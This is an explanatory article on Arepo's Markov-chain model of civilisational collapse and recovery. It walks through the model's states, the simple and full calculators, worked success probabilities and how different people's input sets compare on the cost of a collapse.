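# Arepo's Markov-chain model of civilisational collapse and recovery

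## What is the model, and what question does it answer?

Arepo's model of civilisational collapse estimates how much of humanity's long-run future a catastrophe destroys when it leaves survivors. In the model, civilisation moves between a handful of technological states, from preindustrial farming to colonies around other stars, with a fixed probability for each move. Arepo published it between 2022 and 2024 in a sequence called *Courting Virgo* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). The sequence is named after the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Arepo treats as the region our descendants might settle.

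Suppose a nuclear war wrecks industry across the world and some millions of people survive. They might rebuild within a few centuries and carry on much as before, in which case the war, however terrible for the people it killed, made little difference to the far future. Or they might find industry harder to build than their ancestors did, collapse again, and die out without leaving the Earth. Which outcome is more likely matters a great deal to longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. To divide their limited money and people between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters, they need some idea of how the two compare.

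### Existential risk and recovery

Longtermists usually think about this in terms of existential risk, meaning the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors in a collapse or dystopia they cannot escape. In practice, they focus mostly on extinction. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) connects this focus to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between nobody dying and 99% dying, because only the last 1% of deaths would end humanity's future.

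Arepo answers with a similar comparison of three outcomes. Humanity could go extinct within decades, last roughly 600 million years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, or spread among the stars for much of the life of the universe. The difference in value between the second and third outcomes is far greater than between the first and second. So someone who cares about extinction for Parfit's reason should also care about anything that makes the third outcome less likely, as the death of 99% of people might. From this long-run point of view, Parfit's ranking holds only if the surviving 1% keep most of humanity's chance of reaching the third outcome. If they kept a tenth of it, the ranking would reverse.

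Arepo cites the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates in *The Precipice* as evidence that longtermists assume the survivors would do well. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He presumably does not think a nuclear catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than an AI one, so it is fair to infer that the low figure reflects his confidence about what would happen afterwards.

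The sequence opens with *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022), which objects that the term "existential catastrophe" treats a question of degree as a yes-or-no question. Ord himself expects even an "unrecoverable" dystopia to end some day, and says that humanity would then be more likely to fall further than to rise. On that account, the harm is a lower probability of success, and every setback does some harm of the same kind. Arepo gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a small setback.

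Arepo finds that writers also use "recovery" in several senses: the return of industry, of present-day technology, or of a space programme able to settle other worlds. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how societies might recover from collapse, estimated the chance that a preagricultural population would regain industry, using a grid of scenarios and extinction rates. Her analysis stops at something like early nineteenth-century England, and it concerns a first recovery, with coal still in the ground at a large American mine. She has since labelled the research outdated and now considers its conclusion too optimistic, but she has not offered a new figure. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill put his confidence in recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if the easily accessible fossil fuels have gone. The book's account of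 recovery also stops at the first industrial revolution.

Arepo has two complaints about such estimates. They concern a return to some earlier level of technology, when what a longtermist wants to know is whether civilisation would go on to reach the stars. And they cover one collapse. A civilisation that regains modern technology also regains the means to wreck itself, and might do so many times over. The 2025 essay puts the first complaint as a product:

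P(reaching the stars | catastrophe) = P(recovery | catastrophe) × P(reaching the stars | recovery)

Arepo reports a reasonably large literature on the first factor and very little, if any, on the second. Arepo suggests this is because people think recovery is the hard part and take our own history as proof that the rest can be done. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the disaster-resilience group ALLFED, pointed out that his own earlier cost-effectiveness analysis of nuclear war had explicitly modelled recovery from collapse, and Arepo accepted the correction.

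### States and moves

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the others, where only the present state matters. How a civilisation got to where it is has no effect on where it goes next. Two lines are enough for an example, with numbers invented for the purpose:

- From a dangerous technological age: 50% reach the stars, 20% go extinct, 30% fall to a preindustrial state.
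- From a preindustrial state: 90% climb back to the dangerous age, 10% go extinct.

The success probability from the dangerous age, *s*, is the chance of eventually reaching the stars, counting all later collapses and reboots (a reboot is a new technological civilisation that arises after a collapse). It satisfies *s* = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × *s*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.68. The *s* on the right-hand side accounts for every attempt after the first. From the preindustrial state, the probability is 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.62.

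Arepo's chain has more states but works the same way. The current list of states comes from a revision in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023).

| State | Definition | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The kind of life the user values has died out, with none of it having escaped the Earth | None |
| Preindustrial | Technology below that of the first industrial revolution | Industrial, extinction |
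| Industrial | Technology comparable to the first industrial revolution, but no means of wrecking civilisation | Future perils, extinction |
| Current perils | Our own situation since 1945 | Any other state |
| Future perils | The same danger, in a civilisation that has already had a serious setback | Any state except current perils |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements, isolated enough that one catastrophe is unlikely to destroy both | Interstellar, extinction, or back to an earlier stage |
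| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, or lasting safety gained some other way | None |

"Perils" is short for "the time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the period when a civilisation can wreck itself but does not yet have self-sustaining settlements isolated from one another. Arepo dates the start of ours to the first nuclear weapons.

Some of these boundaries are loose. Arepo's rough test for an industrial revolution is that energy captured per person rises more than five times as much in one century as in any of the previous five centuries. A "multiplanetary" civilisation need not occupy two planets. A hollowed-out asteroid or an extremely well-maintained bunker could count as a settlement, as long as it could found new ones if all the others disappeared.

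In the model, a civilisation must pass through the perils to get from the industrial state to the multiplanetary one. Arepo is more than 98% confident that this is right in practice. Moving enough material off the Earth to found a lasting colony takes far more energy than diverting an asteroid, and a civilisation that can divert asteroids can also aim them at the Earth. The model also has no direct transition from industrial back to preindustrial, because Arepo thinks it unlikely, but a user who disagrees can add one.

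In this model, interstellar civilisations are permanently safe. Arepo argues that few threats could reach every colony, and that a technology able to destroy an interstellar civilisation would probably have appeared and destroyed civilisation in the centuries before it became interstellar. There is also a pragmatic argument. If the universe contains dangers that can wipe out an interstellar civilisation, there is much less future to win or lose, so a calculation of what is at stake can concentrate on the case where it doesn't.

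The model has no separate states for permanent stagnation and inescapable dystopia, which Ord and others list as distinct kinds of existential catastrophe. Arepo treats both as routes to extinction, because a society that never leaves the Earth will die out when the planet becomes uninhabitable, if not sooner. A lasting tyranny that spreads through the universe is an awkward case because it counts as a success in the model. Arepo sets it aside as a question of how good the future is.

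### From the first version to the calculators

Arepo published the opening post on 30 October 2022, with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which pays for longtermist projects. A post on terminology and one on the model completed the first batch, and the model came in three versions:

- The cyclical version gives every civilisation the same chances as its predecessors had at the same level of technology.
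- In the decay version the chances depend on how many collapses have gone before, so that, for instance, each civilisation can inherit poorer resources than the last.
- The perils-focused version also divides the time of perils into years of progress, so that a recession or a pandemic can cost a civilisation a few years without bringing it down, and it counts settlements one by one in the multiplanetary state.

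The revision of 10 November 2023 made two changes to the cyclical version, one of which was to remove a state called "survival". This state covered the years or decades immediately after an extreme catastrophe, when people would be struggling to find food. Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through such a period, and commenters on her work thought even that was too pessimistic, so the state had almost no effect on the answer.

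It also split the time of perils into ours, which nobody will ever return to, and all later ones. Arepo gives three reasons for expecting these to differ. A later civilisation would start its time of perils from the beginning and have to survive its own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas ours has already survived eight decades of near misses. It would also have little or no fossil fuel. But it would have at least one cataclysm to learn from and the remains of earlier technology to study. The split is still coarse because it gives every later civilisation the same odds, whether it is the second or the twentieth.

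In 2024 Arepo released two calculators, one for this simple chain and one for the more detailed versions, and announced a "next and final post" with findings from the detailed one. That post seems never to have appeared. Arepo returned to the subject on 19 October 2025 with a much simpler equation, in the fruit-picking essay, and in the comments called the sequence's version "my old model". Another comment there describes the earlier work as mainly a framework for asking the question, and the essay as the first serious effort to answer it.

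### Measuring what a collapse costs

To turn probabilities into costs, Arepo supposes that becoming interstellar brings some enormous value *V*, next to which anything humanity achieves otherwise is negligible. The expected value of being in a state is then

value of state = *V* × success probability from that state

Extinction reduces the success probability to zero, so it costs the whole of *V* × (present success probability). Any other event costs *V* times the difference it makes to the success probability. Dividing the second by the first removes *V*:

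proportionate cost = (present success probability − success probability after the event) ÷ present success probability

Extinction has a proportionate cost of 1. An event that helps, such as founding a lasting settlement off the Earth, normally has a negative cost. We can rank dangers without knowing how large *V* is, although its size matters for deciding whether to work on the far future at all. Preventing an event with a proportionate cost of 0.1 is worth as much as preventing an extinction that is ten times less likely. Arepo gives the example of a nuclear war that lowers the success probability by 51%. Someone with twice as good a chance of preventing that war as of preventing extinction by AI should work on preventing the war, even if it would almost never kill everyone.

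The same scale can measure much smaller events. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.2%, an economic depression that sets progress back ten years adds ten years of exposure, which cuts the chance of getting through the perils without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse lowers the chance of success by 20%, the depression reduces the future's expected value by 0.4%. Arepo meant these numbers only as a very rough indication.

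In the two-line chain above, a fall to the preindustrial state reduces the probability of success from 0.68 to 0.62, a proportionate loss of 0.1. This is exactly the chance of dying out before returning to the time of perils, whatever the odds are once there. When every time of perils is alike, the probability of success from the preindustrial state is the chance of returning multiplied by the probability of success from the perils, so the repeated collapses cancel out when the two states are compared. For the cyclical version of 2022, a single-recovery estimate of the kind Arepo criticises is therefore enough to calculate the proportionate loss, as long as "recovery" means returning to the perils. On that reading, MacAskill's 95% would make such a collapse at most 5% as bad as extinction.

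Splitting the perils changes this. If later attempts have a 30% chance of reaching the stars directly, a 20% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of another collapse, and the other numbers stay the same, the present success probability is 0.65. A fall to the preindustrial state lowers it to 0.49, so the proportionate loss rises from 0.1 to 0.24. The argument for taking collapse more seriously than the recovery estimates suggest therefore depends on later attempts being harder than ours, not just on the possibility that there could be many of them.

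This measure leaves out quality of life and delay. Arepo treats quality of life as constant, so a collapse that left people with crueller values would count as no worse than one that left them kinder. Arepo notes that if quality of life were included, a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, with a proportionate cost above 1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose estimates of the scale of a settled universe Arepo draws on, calculated that even a delay of ten million years would make little relative difference, though Arepo allows that a longer delay within the Earth's lifetime might matter.

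The measure also gives no value to a civilisation that never reaches the stars. One that lived well on Earth for 600 million years and died with it would score zero, the same as one that died next year. In the opening post, Arepo complained that calling such a future an existential catastrophe needlessly biases the discussion towards totalising views of population, on which more good lives are always better. Arepo holds such a view, and the constant *V* makes the model treat that future as being as bad as early extinction.

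## How does the simple calculator put a cost on collapse?

The simple calculator is a web page where users estimate, for each state, how likely each possible next state is. The page then calculates the probability of success from every state. It stores the inputs in its web address, so two people who disagree can swap links and look for the estimates they disagree on. Users can also change some inputs to represent a decision, such as a donation or a career choice, and see how much the probability of success changes.

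The probabilities aren't tied to any time period. An input of 0.46 for moving from current perils to the multiplanetary state means there is a 46% chance that this is the next change of state, whether it takes fifty years or five hundred.

### Arepo's example

Arepo published one set of inputs as an example, calling it an early estimate that readers should not take too seriously.

| From | Extinction | Preindustrial | Industrial | Future perils | Multiplanetary | Interstellar |
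|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perils | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Future perils | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 | – | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Preindustrial | 0.15 | – | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Industrial | 0.02 | – | – | 0.98 | – | – |
| Multiplanetary | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | – | 0.71 |

The 0.21 is for a direct fall from current perils to future perils. Arepo has in mind a global shock that destroys much of modern technology but leaves the nuclear arsenals and a decent part of industry intact or quick to restore. The 0.05 is for moving from current perils to lasting safety without first founding a second settlement, which Arepo thinks could only happen through a benevolent artificial general intelligence.

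The inputs draw loosely on March 2024 forecasts from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. Forecasters gave a 70% chance of a sustainable human presence off the Earth by 2100 and a 2% chance of human extinction by then. They also gave a 69% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million this century, it would be back above a billion by 3000. None of these forecasts converts directly into an input. For instance, the 0.85 chance of getting from the preindustrial state to the industrial one has no deadline, unlike the 69% forecast.

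Let *C*, *F*, *I*, *P* and *M* be the success probabilities from current perils, future perils, and the industrial, preindustrial and multiplanetary states. Success from extinction is 0 and from the interstellar state is 1. Each of the other states has a success probability equal to the average of those it can lead to, weighted by the inputs:

- *I* = 0.98*F*
- *P* = 0.85*I*
- *M* = 0.71 + 0.25*F* + 0.01*I*
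- *F* = 0.01 + 0.13*M* + 0.42*I* + 0.22*P*
- *C* = 0.05 + 0.46*M* + 0.21*F* + 0.14*I* + 0.07*P*

The first two equations give *P* = 0.833*F*, and the third becomes *M* = 0.71 + 0.2598*F*. Putting these into the fourth leaves a single unknown:

*F* = 0.1023 + 0.6286*F*, so *F* = 0.1023 ÷ 0.3714 ≈ 0.275

The two numbers on the right are probabilities for a civilisation in future perils. It has a 10% chance of reaching the stars without another collapse, and a 63% chance of suffering some setback and later returning to future perils. The remaining 27% is the chance of extinction. Since a return to future perils puts it back in the same position, its eventual chance of success is 10 in 37. On average it would go through 2.7 such periods, counting the first, before reaching the stars or going extinct.

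The last equation simplifies in the same way, to *C* = 0.377 + 0.525*F*. On these inputs, our civilisation has a 38% chance of reaching the stars without any serious setback, and is more likely than not to enter future perils. Later attempts raise its total chance of success to 52%.

| State | Success probability | Proportionate cost of moving there now |
|---|---|---|
| Current perils | 0.52 | 0 |
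| Future perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.78 | −0.50 |

These figures match Arepo's published table. A fall to the preindustrial state is 56% as bad as extinction, and the benefit of founding a lasting second settlement would be half as large as the harm of extinction.

How much each danger matters overall also depends on how likely it is. Extinction has a 0.07 probability of being the next move and a cost of 1, so its expected cost, probability times cost, is 0.07. The expected costs of the three lesser falls are 0.04 for the preindustrial state, 0.07 for the industrial state and 0.10 for future perils. They total about 0.21, three times the figure for extinction. If these inputs were right, a longtermist who worked only on preventing extinction would be ignoring most of the danger, though some of the lesser falls might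 be harder to prevent.

### Where the cost comes from

In this calculator there is only one way up from the preindustrial state, through the industrial state to future perils. That lets us write the cost of a preindustrial collapse as

proportionate cost = 1 − (chance of regaining perils-level technology) × (success from future perils ÷ success now)

With Arepo's inputs, this is 1 − 0.833 × 0.53 = 0.56. The 0.833 is the chance of what Arepo's 2025 essay calls recovery, and the 0.53 is the ratio of a later civilisation's prospects at that point to ours today.

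Most of the 0.56 cost of a preindustrial collapse comes from the assumption that later civilisations will find the time of perils much harder than we do. We can see this by changing one factor at a time. If recovery from the preindustrial and industrial states were certain, the cost would still be 0.43. If the chance of recovery stayed at 0.833 but future perils had the same odds as current perils, the cost would fall to 0.17. (The 0.21 chance of a setback to future perils then becomes a loop from the state to itself.) Our success probability would also rise to 0.79, because a second attempt would be as good as the first.

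The assumption about how a later civilisation would do once it had regained modern technology has the least support. The Metaculus forecasts Arepo lists cover extinction, population loss, regrowth after a collapse, and the first steps off the Earth, but not this. Arepo gives a later civilisation a 13% chance that its next transition is to becoming multiplanetary, compared with 46% for ours, and the results depend almost entirely on a few guesses like these. Doubling the 13% to 26%, and taking the difference from its chance of falling back to the industrial state, lowers the cost of a preindustrial collapse from 0.56 to 0.42.

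### Five other assessments

Arepo also collected inputs from five other people. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on the sequence, and Siao Si Looi, who illustrated the 2025 essay, each contributed a set. Sjir Hoeijmakers and two unnamed researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research gave what Arepo describes as off-the-cuff assessments. The links to the inputs are in the same order as the names, which shows whose numbers are whose. The results below apply the same equations to those published inputs, and none of the five has endorsed the results as a considered view.

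| Assessment | Success now | Chance of regaining perils-level technology | Success from future perils ÷ success now | Cost of preindustrial collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Potsdam researcher 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Hoeijmakers | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Arepo | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Looi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Potsdam researcher 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

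The estimated harm from a collapse ranges from almost none to almost as much as from extinction. General pessimism about the future doesn't explain this range, because Hoeijmakers and Potsdam researcher 2 give humanity nearly the same chance of success today, yet a preindustrial collapse comes out five times as bad under one's inputs as under the other's.

Grilo sets the chance of extinction at 1% in every state, and the chance of moving up at 99% from both the preindustrial and the industrial state. Survivors of a collapse therefore lose about 2% of their chance of success on the way back up, and almost nothing after that. Grilo also sets the chance of falling from current perils to either of those states at zero, so the 0.02 is the loss from a collapse that can't be our next transition under these inputs.

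At the other end, Potsdam researcher 2 gives us a 39% chance of going straight from current perils to lasting safety, and gives later civilisations no chance of doing so. They can reach safety only through the multiplanetary state. They have a 7% chance of getting to that state on each attempt, and would fall back from it to future perils about three times in four. They also have a 50% chance of dying out each time they pass through the industrial state. Their chance of success from future perils is 3%, compared with 42% for us now. Even if nobody ever died out in the industrial state, a preindustrial collapse would cost 0.78, because later civilisations would still lack our chance of going straight to safety.

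Looi reaches nearly the same cost as Arepo for a different reason. Looi uses the same inputs for current and future perils, including an 80% chance of a setback that leaves civilisation in the time of perils, so later attempts are no harder than ours. But Looi gives preindustrial survivors a 49% chance of extinction before they industrialise, and industrial societies a 19% chance of extinction before they reach the time of perils. The whole cost of 0.59 is the chance of never getting back to the time of perils. Someone who agreed with Looi would want to help survivors rebuild industry. On Arepo's inputs, there is more to gain from improving survivors' prospects after that, for instance by leaving them more usable resources.

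Arepo, Hoeijmakers and Potsdam researcher 1 give almost the same chance of recovery, 0.82 to 0.84. Their estimates of the cost of collapse differ because only Arepo expects later civilisations to do much worse than ours in the time of perils. Hoeijmakers gives later civilisations a lower chance than ours of going extinct next (0.08 against 0.15), a somewhat higher chance of becoming multiplanetary, and a higher chance of falling back.

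Four of the six assessments rate later attempts as about as promising as our own, so a conventional estimate of the chance of recovery would have given nearly the same cost. This counts slightly against Arepo's argument that such estimates miss most of the damage. But six people, several of whom answered off the cuff, are too few to establish much about what informed people believe, and some may have entered identical inputs only because they had no particular view about how later civilisations would differ.

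The assessments also differ on whether collapses short of extinction matter more than immediate extinction, when each is weighted by its chance of happening next. In Potsdam researcher 2's assessment, these collapses matter 3.5 times as much, and in Arepo's about three times as much. In Looi's, the two are close. In the other three, immediate extinction matters far more.

### Averages over an unknown number of attempts

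Arepo calls the simple calculator a blunt instrument, mainly because civilisation can return to some states, and each input for such a state has to be an average over all visits to it. The right weights for that average depend on the expected number of collapses, which depends on the inputs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first reboot has a 20% chance of reaching the stars from its time of perils without another collapse, that every later one has a 5% chance, and that each has a 60% chance of collapsing and climbing back to the perils. On average there will be 1.5 further attempts after the first, so the correct average chance of success is (20 + 1.5 × 5) ÷ 2.5 = 11%. If the 60% falls to 30%, there will be fewer of the later attempts, which are less likely to succeed, so the correct average rises to 15.5%, even though no individual civilisation's chance of direct success has changed.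 A user who changes only the chance of collapse and leaves the average at 11% will therefore get the wrong answer.

Averaging also distorts the cost of smaller disasters. In Arepo's example, a direct fall to future perils costs 0.47, and falling all the way to preindustrial farming adds only 0.09. It is hard to believe that a shock that left much of industry standing would be nearly half as bad as extinction. The calculator produces this result because it gives a civilisation that has just suffered such a shock the same prospects as one rebuilding centuries later, perhaps for the third or fourth time. Arepo's reasons for expecting later attempts to go differently, such as restarting at the beginning of the nuclear age with little or no fossil fuel, apply much better to the second case. The direct fall to future perils also supplies almost half of the 0.21 that the lesser falls contribute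 in the example, so a lower, more realistic cost for it would reduce the amount by which their contribution exceeds extinction's.

Arepo recommends the simple calculator for comparing strong differences of opinion and for checking whether a choice looks good or bad across a range of assumptions. For forecasting, or whenever precision matters, Arepo suggests the full calculator, which can use different odds for each reboot.

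## What does the full calculator add, and what does it find?

The full calculator is a Python program that combines the decay and perils-focused versions of the model, so each civilisation has its own odds. It takes about 65 inputs, but most of them set the shapes of a few kinds of curve. Arepo suggests adjusting the curves on a graphing website until they look right, then copying the numbers into the program. Where possible, the default inputs draw on Metaculus forecasts, the history of world GDP, and Michael Aird's database of published risk estimates.

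### How the odds change during a time of perils

A progress year is a level of technology, measured by the years of uninterrupted progress a civilisation needs to reach it from the start of its time of perils. Arepo's default puts us at progress year 71, although the calculator came out 79 years after 1945, because recessions and other setbacks have delayed our progress.

In each progress year there is some chance of extinction, of a fall to preindustrial or industrial technology, and of becoming multiplanetary. These annual chances start near zero, rise as the relevant technologies develop, and level off. A draft description of the program gives the curve as

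*y* = *B* ÷ (1 + *u*^(−*A*) · *e*^(−*u*)), where *u* = (*x* − *E*) ÷ (*C* · *D*^*k*)

- *y* is the chance of the move during a year spent at progress year *x*.
- *B* is the ceiling that the annual chance approaches.
- *C* sets how many years the curve takes to rise.
- *E* is the progress year in which the chance first rises above zero.
- *A* sets how sharply the curve bends.
- *k* is the number of reboots so far, which is 0 for us.
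- *D* is the factor by which each reboot stretches the curve.
- *e* is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The released code may differ from the draft in its details, but its inputs play the same roles. It also adds a small constant background risk to the chances of extinction and collapse.

For a fall to industrial technology, the defaults are *B* = 0.0056, *C* = 180, *E* = 0 and *A* = 0.9. In progress year 71, *u* is 71 ÷ 180 = 0.394, which makes *u*^(−0.9) equal to 2.31 and *e*^(−*u*) equal to 0.674. The annual chance is therefore 0.0056 ÷ (1 + 2.31 × 0.674) = 0.0022, or about 0.2%. The same calculation for the other moves, leaving out background risk, gives these figures:

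| Move from our time of perils | Ceiling on annual chance | Annual chance in progress year 71 | Annual chance in progress year 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.054% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Preindustrial | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Industrial | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.32% |
| Multiplanetary | 7% | 0.002% | 0.73% |

With these inputs, a fall to industrial technology is by far the most likely of the four moves today. The chance of becoming multiplanetary overtakes the chance of that fall shortly before progress year 100.

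Later civilisations have the same ceilings but approach them more slowly, because Arepo expects each civilisation to use up the most accessible resources. With the default *D* of 3.5, we would have a 0.73% annual chance of becoming multiplanetary in progress year 120, while the first reboot would reach that chance in progress year 245 and the second in 683. Both reboots would be exposed to collapse throughout the extra years.

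### Small setbacks

A civilisation can also lose a few years of progress without leaving the time of perils. The user sets the annual chance of such a setback and picks one of three rules for its size:

- Under the exponential rule, each extra year lost is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Arepo finds this implausibly optimistic, because it makes a loss of more than a few years vastly less likely than a small one.
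- Under the linear rule, the chance falls in a straight line as the setback gets larger. Arepo finds this implausibly pessimistic. It predicts many multi-year setbacks, whereas world GDP has almost never fallen back by more than two years.
- The mean rule averages the two, and is the default.

The choice of setback rule strongly affects the expected loss. A setback from progress year 71 loses an average of about 24 years of progress under the linear rule and about 3.5 under the exponential rule, so the mean rule gives roughly 13 or 14. With the default 5.7% chance of a setback each year, the mean rule's expected loss is about three quarters of a year of progress per year. This loss grows as a civilisation advances, because it has more progress to lose, and by about progress year 90 it cancels out the expected gain. A civilisation can still get past that point, but it needs a long run without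 a bad setback.

This looks much harsher than our own history. The same rule, applied to the years since 1945, would give a loss of about thirty years of progress, compared with the eight that Arepo's default assumes. Arepo defends the mean rule on the grounds that we know very little about how far a modest shock could unravel civilisation.

### Before and after the perils

Outside the time of perils, the calculations are simpler. For a preindustrial civilisation, the user enters the expected number of years to regain industry and an annual risk of extinction, both of which can grow with each reboot. By default, the first reboot is expected to take about 11,100 years, with an annual extinction risk of 1.2 in 100,000, which gives an 87% chance of regaining industry. The industrial stage that follows lasts about 380 years and carries a 0.3% risk of extinction.

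For a multiplanetary civilisation, the risk of extinction falls with each new settlement. With *n* settlements it is

risk = *a* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − 2) + *c*

where *a* is the risk with two settlements, *b* is the share of it that each further settlement removes, and *c* is a minimum. The defaults are 0.12, 0.45 and 0, so the risk at each step is 12% with two settlements, 6.6% with three and 3.6% with four. Similar curves govern the loss of settlements and the fall back to a time of perils. A user who thinks people will become more prone to destroy one another as they spread can make the risk of losing settlements rise instead. The chance of becoming interstellar follows an S-curve in the number of settlements. Arepo reckons that the solar system has enough rocky material for perhaps a couple of dozen settlements that could really sustain themselves, after which people would have to look further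 afield.

### Three scenarios

Arepo published results for a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs, and David Denkenberger supplied a third set while reviewing the post. In the table, a collapse leads to the first reboot, whereas the simple calculator averages over all later civilisations.

| Scenario | Success probability now | Cost of falling to preindustrial | Cost of falling to industrial | Cost of becoming multiplanetary |
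|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −0.50 |
| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Optimistic | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The pessimistic inputs are the program's defaults, and Arepo says they are closer to a best guess than the optimistic ones. They describe a fragile world in which, for instance, getting energy has become so costly that one large shock could make industry collapse. The optimistic inputs assume that rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time, which Arepo thinks is the view most longtermists hold.

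The loss from a fall to industrial technology differs almost twentyfold between the scenarios, and the main reason collapse is harmful differs too. In the pessimistic scenario, the success probability is 0.384 now and 0.249 from the start of the first reboot's time of perils. The difference of 0.135 is about four fifths of the 0.167 lost in a preindustrial collapse, and the remaining fifth comes from the chance of never regaining our level of technology. In the other two scenarios, most of the preindustrial loss comes from the risk of never regaining industry. Denkenberger's success probability, for example, falls from 0.62 to 0.57 after a collapse to industrial technology, and to 0.45 after a collapse to preindustrial technology.

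The pessimistic result also depends on what happens after the first reboot. From the published success probabilities, we can work out each civilisation's chance of becoming multiplanetary before it collapses or dies out. It is about 44% for us, 31% for the first reboot, 18% for the second, 7% for the third and 2% for the fourth. The decline is steep because the factor of 3.5 compounds with each reboot, so the third reboot's curves are 43 times as long as ours. The fifth reboot would take about 57,000 years to get from its industrial revolution to its time of perils.

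If the slowdown instead stopped after the first reboot, so that every later civilisation also had a 31% chance, most would collapse, but nearly all of those would recover and try again. The success probability from the first reboot's time of perils would rise from 0.25 to about 0.6, and our own would rise too. A preindustrial collapse would then lower our probability of success by only about 0.13, nearly all of it because we might never recover. So even on Arepo's pessimistic inputs, one slower reboot does little harm by itself. Most of the harm comes from assuming that each civilisation will be several times slower than the one before, without limit. Arepo mentions that a user could edit the code to make the decline level off after a reboot or two, but none of the published scenarios does so.

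### Which dangers matter most

Arepo's spreadsheet also shows what happens to the pessimistic scenario when one kind of danger disappears.

| Change to the pessimistic scenario | Success probability now | Cost of falling to preindustrial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.44 |
| No technology-driven direct extinction in any time of perils | 0.393 | 0.45 |
| The same, and no direct extinction from the multiplanetary state | 0.557 | 0.45 |
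| No technology-driven falls to industrial from our own time of perils | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| No technology-driven falls to preindustrial from our own time of perils | 0.399 | 0.46 |

Preventing every fall to industrial technology from our own time of perils would raise the success probability by 0.117, compared with only 0.009 for preventing direct extinction in every time of perils. This difference mostly restates the inputs, so it isn't a strong argument for longtermists to work on collapse. The ceiling on annual risk is ten times higher for industrial collapse than for extinction, and the extinction curve takes longer to start rising, so in progress year 71 the risk of industrial collapse is more than a hundred times the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance of extinction this century would have to reject those inputs before considering the result. The program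 also doesn't model AI separately, though many longtermists think most of the chance of extinction this century comes from AI.

Extinction matters much more once a civilisation is multiplanetary. Removing the risk of extinction at that stage as well adds another 0.164, the largest gain in the table, because the defaults give a civilisation with two settlements a 12% risk of extinction at its next step. The gains aren't strictly comparable, though, because this change applies to every civilisation, while the two runs on collapse change only our own time of perils.

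The last column shows that making our own civilisation safer can raise the proportionate cost of the remaining collapses. Without the danger of falling back to industrial technology, we would have a 50% chance of success, while survivors of a preindustrial collapse would still have 22%. The collapse would therefore remove a larger share of our chance of success, raising its proportionate cost from 0.44 to 0.57. Removing extinction from all civilisations raises the chance of success before and after a collapse by about the same proportion, so it hardly changes the proportionate cost.

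None of Arepo's published runs varies the small setbacks. A rough calculation with the default curves gives a success probability of about 0.47 if our own time of perils has no setbacks and everything else stays the same. That increase is most of the gain from preventing industrial collapse altogether, and it comes from an assumption that fits poorly with the last eighty years.

### Wars, pandemics and single lives

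The full calculator tracks years of progress, so it can also estimate the long-run effect of events that would not cause civilisation to collapse. Arepo offers the following proportionate losses as naive examples of how to use it.

| Event | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war without nuclear weapons, as lost progress | 0.019 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| The same war, as faster development of dangerous technology | 0.012 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
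| Averting the Covid pandemic | −0.0033 | −0.00016 | −0.00021 |
| Saving one person's life | −4.7 × 10⁻¹² | −2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | −1.4 × 10⁻¹² |

Two of the Covid figures differ from those in Arepo's table, which appears to misprint them. The table gives the optimistic figure as −0.0016, but it should probably be −0.00016, because the benefit printed beside it (0.00011) divided by a success probability of 0.70 is 0.00016. The table also gives Denkenberger's figure without a minus sign, which would mean that averting the pandemic was harmful.

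Arepo represents the war in two ways. The first moves us back ten years, from progress year 71 to 61, which in the pessimistic scenario reduces the success probability from 0.384 to 0.376. That is 1.9% of the loss from extinction, so preventing such a war would be worth as much as preventing an extinction about fifty times less likely. For a twenty-year setback, the figure would be 3.4%. Arepo's earlier rough estimate for a ten-year depression was only 0.4%. The calculator's figure is higher partly because a collapse is more harmful in this scenario, and partly because further setbacks mean that regaining ten years of progress takes more than ten years.

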